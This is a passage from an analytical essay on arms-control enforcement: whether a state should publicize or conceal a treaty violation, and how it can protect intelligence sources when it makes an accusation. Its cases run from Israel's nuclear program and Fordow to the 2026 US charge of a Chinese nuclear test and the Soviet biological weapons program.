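Nixon did not want to use the jets as leverage, perhaps partly because of domestic politics. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* reports that Kissinger had warned that withholding them would cause "enormous political pressure" at home and force the White House to reveal what it wanted to hide. On July 29, Packard and the acting secretary of state, Elliot Richardson, asked Rabin what Israel's promise meant, whether it would sign the treaty and what it planned to do with its missiles. They had nothing to threaten him with, and he put off answering until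 Prime Minister Golda Meir visited Washington.

Nixon and Meir met alone on September 26. No record of the conversation has surfaced, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or announce a weapon and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing her. In October Rabin assured Washington that Israel would not become a nuclear power. The following February he told Kissinger that, in light of the leaders' conversation, Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. The White House then ended the annual American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona. It did not tell lower-level officials, and in June 1970 one of them was still trying to arrange the next visit. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb.

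This case seems to fit the cell of the table in which E hides the violation, but one of the conditions is doubtful. Carnegie and Carson count Israel as unlikely to comply, relying partly on Kissinger's view that no Israeli leader could give up such an advantage. Yet several senior officials thought pressure was worth trying. Burr and Cohen argue that Nixon left the United States with "no leverage whatsoever" by refusing to use the Phantoms to press Israel. Perhaps nothing short of a complete break with Israel would have worked, as some State Department officials believed. But a government can also make a violation irreversible by deciding not to accept the consequences of reversing it.

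The secret did not last long either. On July 18, 1970, less than ten months after Nixon met Meir, the New York Times reported that the US government assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge this leak in their 2018 article, but in slides for a 2014 talk with the same title, they wrote that concealment had worked and that there were no major leaks until the 1980s.

After that, any Arab government could read about the suspicion in a newspaper. The United States and Israel could still prevent official confirmation, and preventing that may have mattered more than secrecy. An Arab leader who only suspected that Israel had the bomb could choose to do nothing, but an Israeli announcement would have made inaction harder to explain at home. Carnegie and Carson suggest in a footnote that such domestic reactions may matter, but they leave them out of their game. If these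 reactions do matter, quiet toleration can survive a leak as long as both governments refuse to confirm what leaked.

No one knows how many countries would have sought nuclear weapons if Israel had announced its own. Two Arab states, Iraq and Libya, sought them even though Israel had not.

### Brazil

In Brazil's case, the United States did not hide what it knew, although it was just as pessimistic about stopping the program. By 1983 American intelligence expected Brazil to be able to make highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, and thought no foreign government could do much about it. But Argentina was the only neighbor likely to respond, and the two countries had been holding nuclear talks on and off since 1967. American analysts saw intermittent rivalry between them, not open hostility.

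As the argument predicts, no arms race followed. But American pressure did not stop Brazil's nuclear program, and it annoyed Brazil and Argentina so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear technology. Brazil dismantled its program in 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998.

In 1975, according to Carnegie and Carson, Brazil secretly agreed to cancel an order for German reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium from used fuel, in return for arms and security guarantees. Brazil pulled out after the deal leaked to the American press. Exposure seems to have stopped Brazil from complying, whereas in the game it can only make A more willing to comply or have no effect. Brazil might have backed out anyway, but a government that can make concessions in private may be unable to make them once its public knows about them.

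### Adding private pressure

In the game, E can only publicize a program or hide it. Carnegie and Carson recognize that a government can hide a program from others while pressing the violator in private, but they do not treat this as a separate choice. Adding that choice would make little difference in their game because E already knows whether A will give way, which real governments have to guess.

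Suppose we extend the game so that E values each complying state at 1, ignoring the small loss from hiding. If E stays silent, A keeps cheating and B complies, so E gets 1. If E goes public, then with probability *r* A gives way and both states comply, which is worth 2 to E. Otherwise both cheat and E gets 0. Going public is therefore worth 2*r* on average, which is better than silence only if *r* is above 50%.

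A private complaint has a smaller downside. If it works, E gets 2, and if it fails, B still doesn't know about the violation and E gets 1. With a probability *k* of success, it is worth 1 + *k* on average. Even if a private complaint has only a 20% chance of working, publicity is the better choice only if its chance is above 60%. This assumes that the complaint doesn't leak and that B would react badly to exposure. If B would comply in any case, E should choose whichever method is more likely to make A stop.

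Carnegie and Carson also assume that E never accuses an innocent state. E has to show evidence, and B believes it. They say that allowing E to lie would not change the basic results. But honest mistakes, such as the yellow rain charge seems to have been, deserve more attention than they get. In the worked example, B would arm itself if it thought a charge was more than 50% likely to be true and A did not answer it satisfactorily, so a false charge could cause a real violation.

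### Who is accusing, and who is listening

The enforcer in the model wants the rules to survive, but some accusers do not. *Reckless Rhetoric* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) adapts the model to leaders who have little attachment to existing rules and may publicize violations for that reason. It compares Donald Trump's statements about trade discrimination with those of earlier presidents, and finds that he encouraged the belief that other countries were cheating although actual violations had fallen. Such a leader has no reason to hide a violation whose exposure might lead others to abandon the rules. This makes public accusations harder for other governments to interpret, since they might come from a supporter of the treaty or from a government looking for a way out.

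The argument for hiding a violation also depends on there being a third state that might respond by breaking the same treaty. Most of the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow had only two parties, so there was no such state. Exposing a Soviet violation might still have made other countries lose faith in arms control generally, or feel less safe, but these are weaker reasons for silence. The argument is strongest for a treaty with many members, where several states could build the forbidden weapon and are holding back mainly because they think their rivals are too.

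All thirteen cases concern nuclear weapons, and the United States was the enforcer in each. Few other weapons would give a neighbor such a strong reason to respond, and few other governments have had such good intelligence compared with other states. That intelligence advantage has probably shrunk since the 1970s, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge when they mention social media and unauthorized leaks. A government considering hiding a violation today has to ask how long it can keep the secret and what B will conclude when it finds out.

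Iraq's nuclear program shows the risk of keeping quiet about a violation. The United States stayed silent about the program in the 1980s, and its silence became apparent after the 1991 Gulf War, when the rest of the world discovered how far Iraq had got. Carnegie and Carson think this may be one reason governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers in the following years.

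In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the same two scholars recommend an option between publicity and silence. They argue that international organizations can get more information from governments, and act on it, if they can keep it confidential. A state could then report a violation without announcing it to every potential imitator. But confidential reporting alone does not resolve B's suspicion. If B never hears about the report, it sees only silence, and it will be reassured only if it trusts the organization to act.

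## How can a state make its case without losing the source behind it?

In the enforcer's game, state E loses nothing by showing its evidence, but a real government may lose whatever produced it. Intelligence agencies use the term "sources and methods" for the people, devices and techniques that collect information. Evidence detailed enough to convince a doubtful ally also helps the suspected state work out how it was collected. If officials quote a telephone call, the people on the call learn that the line isn't safe. If they describe a meeting, the suspected state can list everyone who was in the room.

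Keeping evidence secret also has drawbacks. Before the 1960 presidential election, President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes showing that the Soviet Union was not ahead of the United States in missiles. He chose not to release them, and Americans went on worrying about a "missile gap" that did not exist, as Carnegie and Carson recall in a 2019 article for Good Authority.

### What each kind of source stands to lose

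| Source | What the suspected state can do once it knows | What the detecting state has left |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic satellite | Cover the site, or build the next one underground | The satellite, which still passes over every other site |
| Intercepted signal | Change its codes, drop its telephones, send couriers | Little or nothing from that channel |
| Access to a computer network | Close the gap and look for others like it | Usually nothing, and others may copy the technique |
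| Human agent | Arrest or kill the agent | Nothing, and other people may refuse to spy |

An accusation based on satellite images usually weakens the source slowly and only in part. Every major power assumes that foreign satellites photograph its territory, so the accusation reveals mainly how sharp the pictures are and what analysts can read in them. The accused state can hide a factory by moving it underground, but that takes years.

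The other three sources work only while the suspected state doesn't know about them. They can be lost in a day if an official stops using a telephone, a technician repairs a server, or the police make an arrest. Losing one may also do harm well beyond the treaty. The intercepted line that revealed a forbidden missile might also have carried warnings of an attack, which is one reason intelligence agencies resist disclosures that diplomats want.

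Some made-up numbers show how a government might weigh this. Suppose that convincing other governments is worth 15 to the detecting state, and that its source is worth 10 over the rest of its useful life. A vague summary has a 40% chance of convincing them and a 10% chance of exposing the source. The full evidence has an 80% chance of convincing them and a 90% chance of exposing the source. Then

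summary: 0.4 × 15 − 0.1 × 10 = 5

full evidence: 0.8 × 15 − 0.9 × 10 = 3.

The summary is better, even though it will probably fail to convince. But the full evidence becomes the better choice if the source's remaining value falls below 7.5, which could happen if the source is about to stop producing intelligence or the suspected state has already found it.

### Ways around the problem

The simplest way to protect a source is to make the accusation without offering evidence, but whether others believe it then depends on the accuser's reputation. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of a violation, and expects Washington to make a bare accusation in 60% of the cases where there is one and in 30% of the cases where there isn't. The accusation raises the outsider's estimate to 33%. If the outsider remembers the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and so expects an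 accusation in 50% rather than 30% of the cases without a violation, the estimate rises only to 23%.

A government can also publish a sanitized summary that omits whatever might identify the source, but outsiders often need those details to check the claim. In the 1980s the Reagan administration released aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America without explaining where and how it had taken them. Democrats replied that the administration had picked the pictures for political effect. If the first version fails to convince, a government may release more information, as the United States did over Russia's 9M729 missile.

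If two sources support the same fact, a government can show one and hide the other. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US ambassador Adlai Stevenson presented the United Nations with U-2 photographs of Soviet missiles on the island. The photographs could support the public case without any mention of Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. The world learned only later that the United States and Britain had also relied on him (Harrington 2022, *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*).

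Soviet police arrested Penkovsky three days before Stevenson spoke, and the Soviet Union executed him the following year. The case shows that a government can keep an agent out of its public argument, but because Penkovsky was already under arrest, it can't show that doing so protected him.

Releasing the U-2 photographs also had a downside. Harrington thinks Kennedy probably found the decision easier because Moscow already knew about the plane and its capabilities. Carnegie and Carson, citing declassified memos, say the release did considerable damage to sources and methods. Both may be right, since Moscow could have known that the plane carried a camera without knowing what analysts could do with its pictures.

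Sometimes a government can find open evidence for a fact it learned in secret. Companies such as Maxar and Planet sell detailed satellite images, and a commercial photograph let outsiders see the Krasnoyarsk radar. But Harrington notes that open sources are much better at showing what a state has than what it intends. A photograph of a tunnel entrance doesn't show what is inside. A government that suddenly draws attention to an obscure site also gives the suspected state a reason to ask who told it where to look.

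A government can also brief allied officials who have security clearance. This may convince them, but they can't show the evidence to their own voters, and every briefing adds people who might leak it. In June 2019 the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers and released a surveillance video that seemed to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from one of the ships. Carnegie and Carson assume that close allies saw more in private, but Germany and Japan still complained publicly about the quality of the evidence.

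### Handing the file to inspectors

The last option is to give the evidence in confidence to an international body. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains why intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other. Agencies are flexible and good at finding the first signs of secret activity, but other governments don't trust their claims. Inspectors have that trust and can visit the site, but they often don't know where to go. An agency's tip can lead them to a building where they collect their own evidence, which everyone can discuss, so the original source may never have to be revealed.

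A government is more likely to share its evidence with inspectors if they can keep it secret. In the earlier example, suppose a confidential file leads to an inspection with a 60% chance of convincing other governments. If the file has a 50% chance of leaking and exposing the source, sharing it is worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, less than the 5 from a vague summary. If better security cuts the risk to 30%, sharing is worth 6, so the government hands over the file.

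*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) gives roughly this reason for confidential reporting. Governments often want to reveal what they know about a violation but hold back for fear of losing sources and methods.

Carnegie and Carson tested this with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states gave it more, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), a chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, presents the same evidence. Other parts of the book apply the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment.

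The increase in sharing is the more convincing result because it follows directly from the change in security, but scholars can count only the confidential disclosures that have since become known. The fall in suspected facilities could have several causes. The agency also gained stronger inspection powers after the 1991 Gulf War, and the end of the Cold War changed many governments' reasons for wanting a bomb. Still, more tips should normally lead to more suspected sites, so better reporting alone should not produce a fall.

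Basing inspections on secret intelligence from governments raises serious objections. The inspection agency has no spies, so it depends on a few governments with large intelligence services and can't easily check what they give it. Carnegie and Carson concede that their solution gives these governments "a subtle form of influence" and conflicts with the ideal of open international institutions.

These governments can also choose which violations to report, as the United States did when it stayed silent about Iraq in the 1980s. If they give an agency tips only about their enemies, it will inspect mainly those enemies, even if every tip is accurate and every inspector is fair.

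Secrecy makes it harder for an accused state to defend itself, because it can't fully answer a document it isn't allowed to study. During the agency's investigation of Iran, the governments that had supplied documents about suspected weapons work barred inspectors from giving Tehran copies of many of them. Iran said the material was forged.

Finally, the agency's members may lose confidence in it. Hibbs (2012) complained in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent a decade changing the agency's inspection system without explaining the changes to its member states. If these states come to see inspectors as an arm of American intelligence, the inspectors will lose the neutrality that made them useful. Acton recognizes risks to both sides but considers sharing intelligence essential. He is probably right about secret facilities, which inspectors have little hope of finding unaided.

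### Fordow: waiting until the secret was lost

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. On September 25, 2009, Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it at a summit in Pittsburgh. American officials told reporters that they had been watching the site for several years. They had wanted to be sure of its use, since a tunnel under construction could serve many purposes.

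On September 21 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter saying that it was building a second enrichment plant, without saying where. American officials believed that Iran wrote because it had discovered that foreign intelligence knew about the site. The three governments briefed the agency and then went public, which their leaders had not planned to do that week.

The timing of the announcement fits the calculation above. As long as Iran thought the plant was secret, announcing it might have stopped the three governments from seeing the work inside. Once Iran knew the plant had been discovered, silence protected much less. The governments still did not reveal how they had found it, and they hardly needed to after Iran's letter admitted that the plant existed.

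Inspectors visited in October and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed. Iran said it had chosen the site for enrichment in 2007. The agency obtained commercial satellite images showing construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Inspectors could question Iran about these images without using secret intelligence, though the images did not prove what the earlier work was for.

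In November the agency's board voted 25 to 3 to urge Iran to stop building, with Russia and China in favor. Iran denied breaking any rule, arguing that it had to declare a plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. The agency held that Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it. Iran finished the plant anyway and was enriching uranium there by early 2012.

The disclosure persuaded governments that often doubted American charges, but it didn't stop the project. The years of silence had let Iran dig the tunnels and build the halls, though the disclosure came before Iran could enrich uranium there in secret, which was the greater danger. The silence would have been much harder to defend if the plant had been closer to operating.

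### Accusations without much evidence: Russia and China

In June 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency stated that Russia had conducted nuclear tests "that have created nuclear yield". It released no details or evidence. Carnegie and Carson considered this a clear case of putting caution ahead of credibility. They thought a long dispute among experts over how to classify very small tests made the problem worse. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the charge as "a crude provocation".

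The February 2026 accusation against China has a longer public record. On February 6, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a test on June 22, 2020. His speech, which the United States circulated as a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, also repeated the finding against Russia. DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. He offered no evidence for either charge.

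The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. China and the United States are among the nine, though both have signed. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes DiNanno's charge as Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

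The treaty's monitoring organization, the CTBTO, replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. China's Ambassador Li Song cited this reply on February 11 to refute the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On February 17 a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The station belongs to the CTBTO's network, so this was open evidence, and citing it exposed no American source.

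Even this small disclosure changed the argument. The CTBTO now said that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question, so no one could still claim that the instruments had recorded nothing. But the events were far below the level of about 500 tons of TNT at which the CTBTO can identify a nuclear test, so the data alone could not establish their cause.

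Independent seismologists at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear testing, were similarly cautious. They found the signal in their own analysis, and its pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion. But earthquakes can produce similar patterns, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute a test. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), NORSAR's head of verification, Ben Dando, said he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence".

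The claim of decoupling, or muffling an explosion to weaken its seismic signal, makes the matter harder to settle. Dando estimated that an ordinary underground explosion of this magnitude would have a yield of perhaps tens of tons. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. An unmuffled explosion of 10 tons and a muffled one of 200 to 400 tons could therefore have the same apparent yield, and the seismic record alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

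Washington may have better evidence that it won't show. Cadell's *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse* cites two people familiar with American monitoring who said the charge most likely drew on internal government reports of low-yield activity at Lop Nur in 2020. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* suggests that the hidden evidence could include images, radioactive traces, intercepted messages or human sources. When Brumfiel asked Yeaw whether the government had anything beyond the seismic readings, Yeaw declined to answer. An official would do that whether he was protecting a valuable source or had no further evidence.

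Few governments have publicly supported Washington's allegation of a Chinese nuclear test. Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that American officials had met repeatedly with partners, including Britain and France. But no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared on February 17. In April, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira judged in *Nuclear Testing* (2026) that the non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, would certainly not criticize China on the basis of American claims.

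Washington had also made the accusation easy for China to answer. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered a return to nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the order just before he made his accusation. China called the accusation a pretext for American tests. On-site inspections under the treaty might have helped, but they are available only once it is in force. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a UN committee resolution supporting the treaty.

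An inspection would now come late, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that the years since 2020 make the event harder to investigate. The United States is trying to improve its evidence for future cases. On September 30 it set off chemical explosives underground. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes the experiment as practice for spotting the kind of hidden test the United States accuses China of conducting.

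Meanwhile, the Wall Street Journal reported in September that the two governments had been "quietly holding talks" about China's arsenal and American doubts over its compliance, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). According to Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, American officials asked for an answer to the accusation on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and China again denied it.

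By October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Such visits might build some trust, but a laboratory tour would reveal little about what happened near Lop Nur in June 2020.

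## What can a private complaint achieve that a public one cannot?

In the extended version of the enforcer's game, a private complaint was attractive because it did little harm if it failed. It may also be more likely to succeed, because the suspected state can stop what it is doing without admitting anything. But a government that complains privately gives up the pressure that comes from committing itself in front of its own voters, and political scientists disagree about how effective that pressure is.

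### Threats in public and in private

Suppose the detecting state, D, tells the suspected state, S, to take down a forbidden radar and threatens to build missile defenses of its own if S refuses. These defenses would be expensive, so S may think D is bluffing.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, explains how publicity can make the threat believable. He models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader repeatedly decides between fighting, giving way and raising the stakes. Giving way in public brings "audience costs", a political penalty at home that grows as the confrontation goes on. If D's leader would lose 3 by carrying out the threat but 5 by dropping it in public, he will carry it out, and S can predict this. If he made the threat in private, he would lose nothing at home by dropping it. Fearon concludes that the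 side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy facing a dictatorship, is less likely to back down.

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, adds that the leader on the receiving end has an audience as well. The reasoning goes like this:

1. D makes its threat in public or in private.
2. S gives way or resists. If it gives way to a public threat, its leader looks weak at home. If it gives way to a private one, few people know that it was threatened.
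3. If S resists, D carries out the threat or drops it. Dropping it hurts D's leader at home only if the threat was public.

Suppose S gains 4 if it keeps the radar and D does nothing, but loses 6 if D carries out the threat. If S takes the radar down quietly, it gets 0. Let *q* be the probability, in S's eyes, that D will act. Keeping the radar is then worth on average

4 × (1 − *q*) − 6 × *q* = 4 − 10*q*.

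A private threat works if 10*q* is greater than 4, so *q* must be above 40%. If the threat is public, S's leader also suffers a humiliation *h* by giving way, so the threat works only if 10*q* is greater than 4 + *h*.

Suppose S thinks D has a 90% chance of carrying out a public threat and a 50% chance of carrying out a private one. If the humiliation of giving in publicly is 3, both threats work. If it is 6, only the private threat works, even though S finds it much less believable. If S thinks D has only a 30% chance of carrying out a private threat, S ignores it and D has to go public.

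Fearon's argument should therefore apply best when S doubts that D is serious and can back down in public without much embarrassment. Kurizaki's applies when S already half believes the threat but its leader can't risk being seen to back down. Treaty violations probably fit Kurizaki's argument more often, because a government that publicly dismantles a forbidden weapon comes close to admitting that it lied.

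Kurizaki's argument works only if S takes a private threat at least somewhat seriously. S might do so because, as Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, even a private threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, which gives a government that doesn't intend to act a reason not to make one. Reputation may also help. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites Anne Sartori's argument that states want others to believe their future threats, which makes bluffing less attractive.

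The evidence is mixed on whether officials believe private threats more than public ones. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to compare Soviet and East German statements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Private statements influenced the assessments more than public ones did, though actions mattered much more than either. Public statements may have had less influence partly because there were so many of them. An American monitoring service recorded over 10,700 public Soviet items about Berlin, many of them meant for other audiences.

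By contrast, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), a survey experiment with American citizens, found that both kinds of threat signaled resolve, public threats slightly more strongly. The Berlin study seems the better guide because it covers officials in a real dispute. But it measured what they believed, and a government may believe a threat and still refuse to give way.

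Audience costs may also be weaker than Fearon assumed. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, cites Barack Obama's 2012 "red line" against the use of chemical weapons in Syria, which Obama did not enforce when the Syrian government used them. Park's model and survey experiment suggest that voters are more forgiving when an issue is complicated, as disputes about radars and missile volumes usually are.

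### Showing resolve in secret

A government can back up a private complaint with secret action. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that covert operations can show an adversary that a state is serious, using the Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan as cases. O'Rourke (2017) summarizes their three reasons in *Article Review 76*: the state spends resources it can't recover, it risks a stronger response from the other side, and its leader takes a political risk at home.

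O'Rourke finds the argument persuasive but notes that covert action is usually cheaper and less risky than open action, so it can also look like weakness. The target may not even recognize it as a message. For instance, if a state that detected a violation secretly sabotaged equipment on its way to a forbidden plant, the violator could take the damage as a warning, as proof that the other side was afraid to act openly, or as a faulty delivery.

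### Complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission

American and Soviet officials exchanged private complaints for years in the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, described its work at a secret Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, later declassified as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

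A complaint usually began when intelligence agencies noticed something odd. Officials from several agencies studied the evidence, and the president decided whether to complain. A senior intelligence officer on the delegation advised on protecting sources, and Graybeal knew of no case in which protecting them had prevented a complaint. Under the commission's rules, neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Graybeal told the senators that this did not give Moscow a veto over what the US government disclosed.

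In 1973 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design at its missile sites. The 1972 Interim Agreement, which accompanied the ABM Treaty, banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, so the silos would have violated it if they were meant to hold missiles. The Soviets replied that they were protected control posts for launching missiles from other silos. Further intelligence supported this explanation, and the Americans closed the matter in early 1977. A public accusation that Moscow was building missile silos would have been false.

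The second complaint was about signs the Americans saw in 1973 and 1974 that the Soviet Union was using the radar of its SA-5 air defense system to track ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air defense equipment for use against such missiles. The Soviet side denied doing this and argued that the treaty did not restrict the use of air defense radars for safety or measurement at test ranges. The United States had said much the same in a 1972 statement, which Graybeal thought may have hurt the American case. The activity stopped shortly after the complaint.

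Washington also complained that the Soviet Union was hiding more of its work on strategic weapons. The concealment had increased substantially during 1974, but by early 1975 American analysts no longer saw it expanding. In 1977 they noticed a large net over a missile silo at a test range. Moscow insisted that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the net, but later removed it.

The Soviet Union also complained that American crews were blocking its satellites' view by putting shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos during construction work. The United States answered that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it reduced their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

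In each of the disputes over the SA-5 radar, the net and the shelters, the accused government denied wrongdoing and then changed its behavior. We would expect this if Kurizaki is right, although the governments may also have had other reasons to change. Buchheim told the senators that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in confidence, including the word "cheating", but not "out in the street".

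Time, like the US government, later credited the commission with settling the complaints made before Reagan took office. But Buchheim noted in a written answer to the senators that none of these practices had affected the strategic balance, so Moscow had given up little by stopping them.

The SS-19 missile mattered more to Moscow. It was much larger than the SS-11, the earlier "light" missile that American negotiators had wanted as a benchmark. They failed to get a size limit in 1972, so they issued their own statement, which the Soviet Union never accepted. When Washington complained in 1975, the Soviet Union kept the missile. The two governments took the dispute to the SALT II negotiations, where they made the SS-19 the upper limit for future light missiles.

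### What the critics saw

Critics who thought the commission hid violations in technical discussion could cite a dispute over old missile launchers. Under procedures agreed in 1974, the Soviet Union had to dismantle an old launcher within four months after a submarine with replacement missiles began sea trials. In early 1976 it had missed the deadline for 41 launchers. It admitted this before the Americans could complain and promised to finish by June 1.

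According to the State Department, the Soviet Union kept that promise. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence documents, wrote that it did not finish until October and had lied. Graybeal told the senators that the delay was a clear violation of the procedures, and the only violation he knew of. But he and a CIA official saw no breach of the Interim Agreement's limits, because the old launchers could no longer fire missiles. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether missing the deadline wasn't at least a technical breach of the agreement, the CIA official replied that he was not a lawyer.

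Muskie also worried about how the commission's work looked to the public. Voters heard specific charges from critics but only general reassurances from the government, and he thought they would believe the charges. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, cites a count of 479 broadcasts, press conferences, debates and speeches between 1976 and 1979 by leaders of one group of critics, the Committee on the Present Danger, a private organization that opposed SALT II.

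Senator John Glenn also objected that an administration that had worked hard to win approval for a treaty would be reluctant to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed, saying that it would want to settle doubts before they undermined the treaty. Both motives are real, and an administration that follows Graybeal's advice still has to decide what to do if the other side's answer is unsatisfactory. After 1983 the commission failed to settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, a much larger project than anything it had dealt with in the 1970s.

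### The Soviet biological weapons program

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a biological institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that his institute belonged to a huge secret weapons program hidden inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization. Its scientists were working on plague and other diseases, including strains that antibiotics could not treat. The program violated the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had helped to write.

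In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a confidential protest. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher also raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They kept the complaint private because they were negotiating with him over German unification and large cuts in weapons, and feared that a scandal would weaken him and turn the US Senate against new treaties. Protecting their source, Pasechnik, was a weaker reason for silence than usual, because he was safe in Britain and Moscow knew he had gone.

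Soviet officials denied the charge but agreed to visits. In January 1991, eight months after the protest, American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Ken Alibek, then its deputy head, later described staff preparing cover stories and cleaning up laboratories before the visits. Even so, the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work. At one institute, a scientist let slip that researchers were working with smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world, both elsewhere, were allowed to keep.

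The private protest got inspectors into buildings that the Soviet Union had hidden for years, but did not produce a confession. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed and ordered an end to it. That September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to inspect one another's sites. They visited civilian facilities in 1993 and 1994, but Russia would not open its military biological laboratories, and the process stalled. In its compliance reports in the 2020s, the State Department was still accusing Russia of having an offensive program.

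It is hard to say whether publicity would have done better. A public charge in 1990 might have forced Gorbachev to act, or it might have helped his opponents in the army and the Communist Party. The United States had also damaged its credibility on this subject with the yellow rain accusation. But the governments that kept quiet had more influence over Moscow in 1990 than they would have later, and they used little of it on biological weapons.

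### The Syrian reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that Israel and the United States believed was a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Syria should have declared any reactor to the IAEA. Neither country had complained to Syria or told the agency before the attack, and neither explained the target afterward.

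President George W. Bush later wrote that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted complete secrecy to avoid forcing Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to retaliate. Assad said Israeli aircraft had hit an unused military building, and did not respond with force. American newspapers had the story by October, but official silence made their reports easier to ignore, as it had with Israel's own nuclear weapons.

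This fits the logic of Kurizaki's argument, although Israel had made no private threat and Syria had no chance to give way before the bombing. The case doesn't prove that silence prevented a war, since Syria was much weaker than Israel and might not have retaliated anyway.

American officials published their evidence in April 2008, saying they had waited partly because they feared a wider conflict. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that the Americans should have told his agency earlier and criticized Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could check it. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found traces of processed uranium, but Syria refused to let them return. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

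### When secrecy helps the violator

A government that receives a private complaint can deny everything without having to convince anyone else. Moscow did this in 1990 and again in 2013, when Washington first complained about the 9M729 missile. The accuser may at least learn something from the denial if it contradicts facts the accuser can check. But outsiders can't test the denial, and the violator's own citizens never learn that their government lied.

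Private talks can also be slow. The SS-19 first flew in April 1973, but the United States did not raise the matter until early 1975, partly because measuring the missile took time and partly because officials disagreed about how to approach the subject. A commission that meets twice a year adds further delay. A violator that needs eighteen months to finish a forbidden weapon may only have to give vague answers at three sessions. It can also use that time to move evidence, as Biopreparat did before the visits of 1991.

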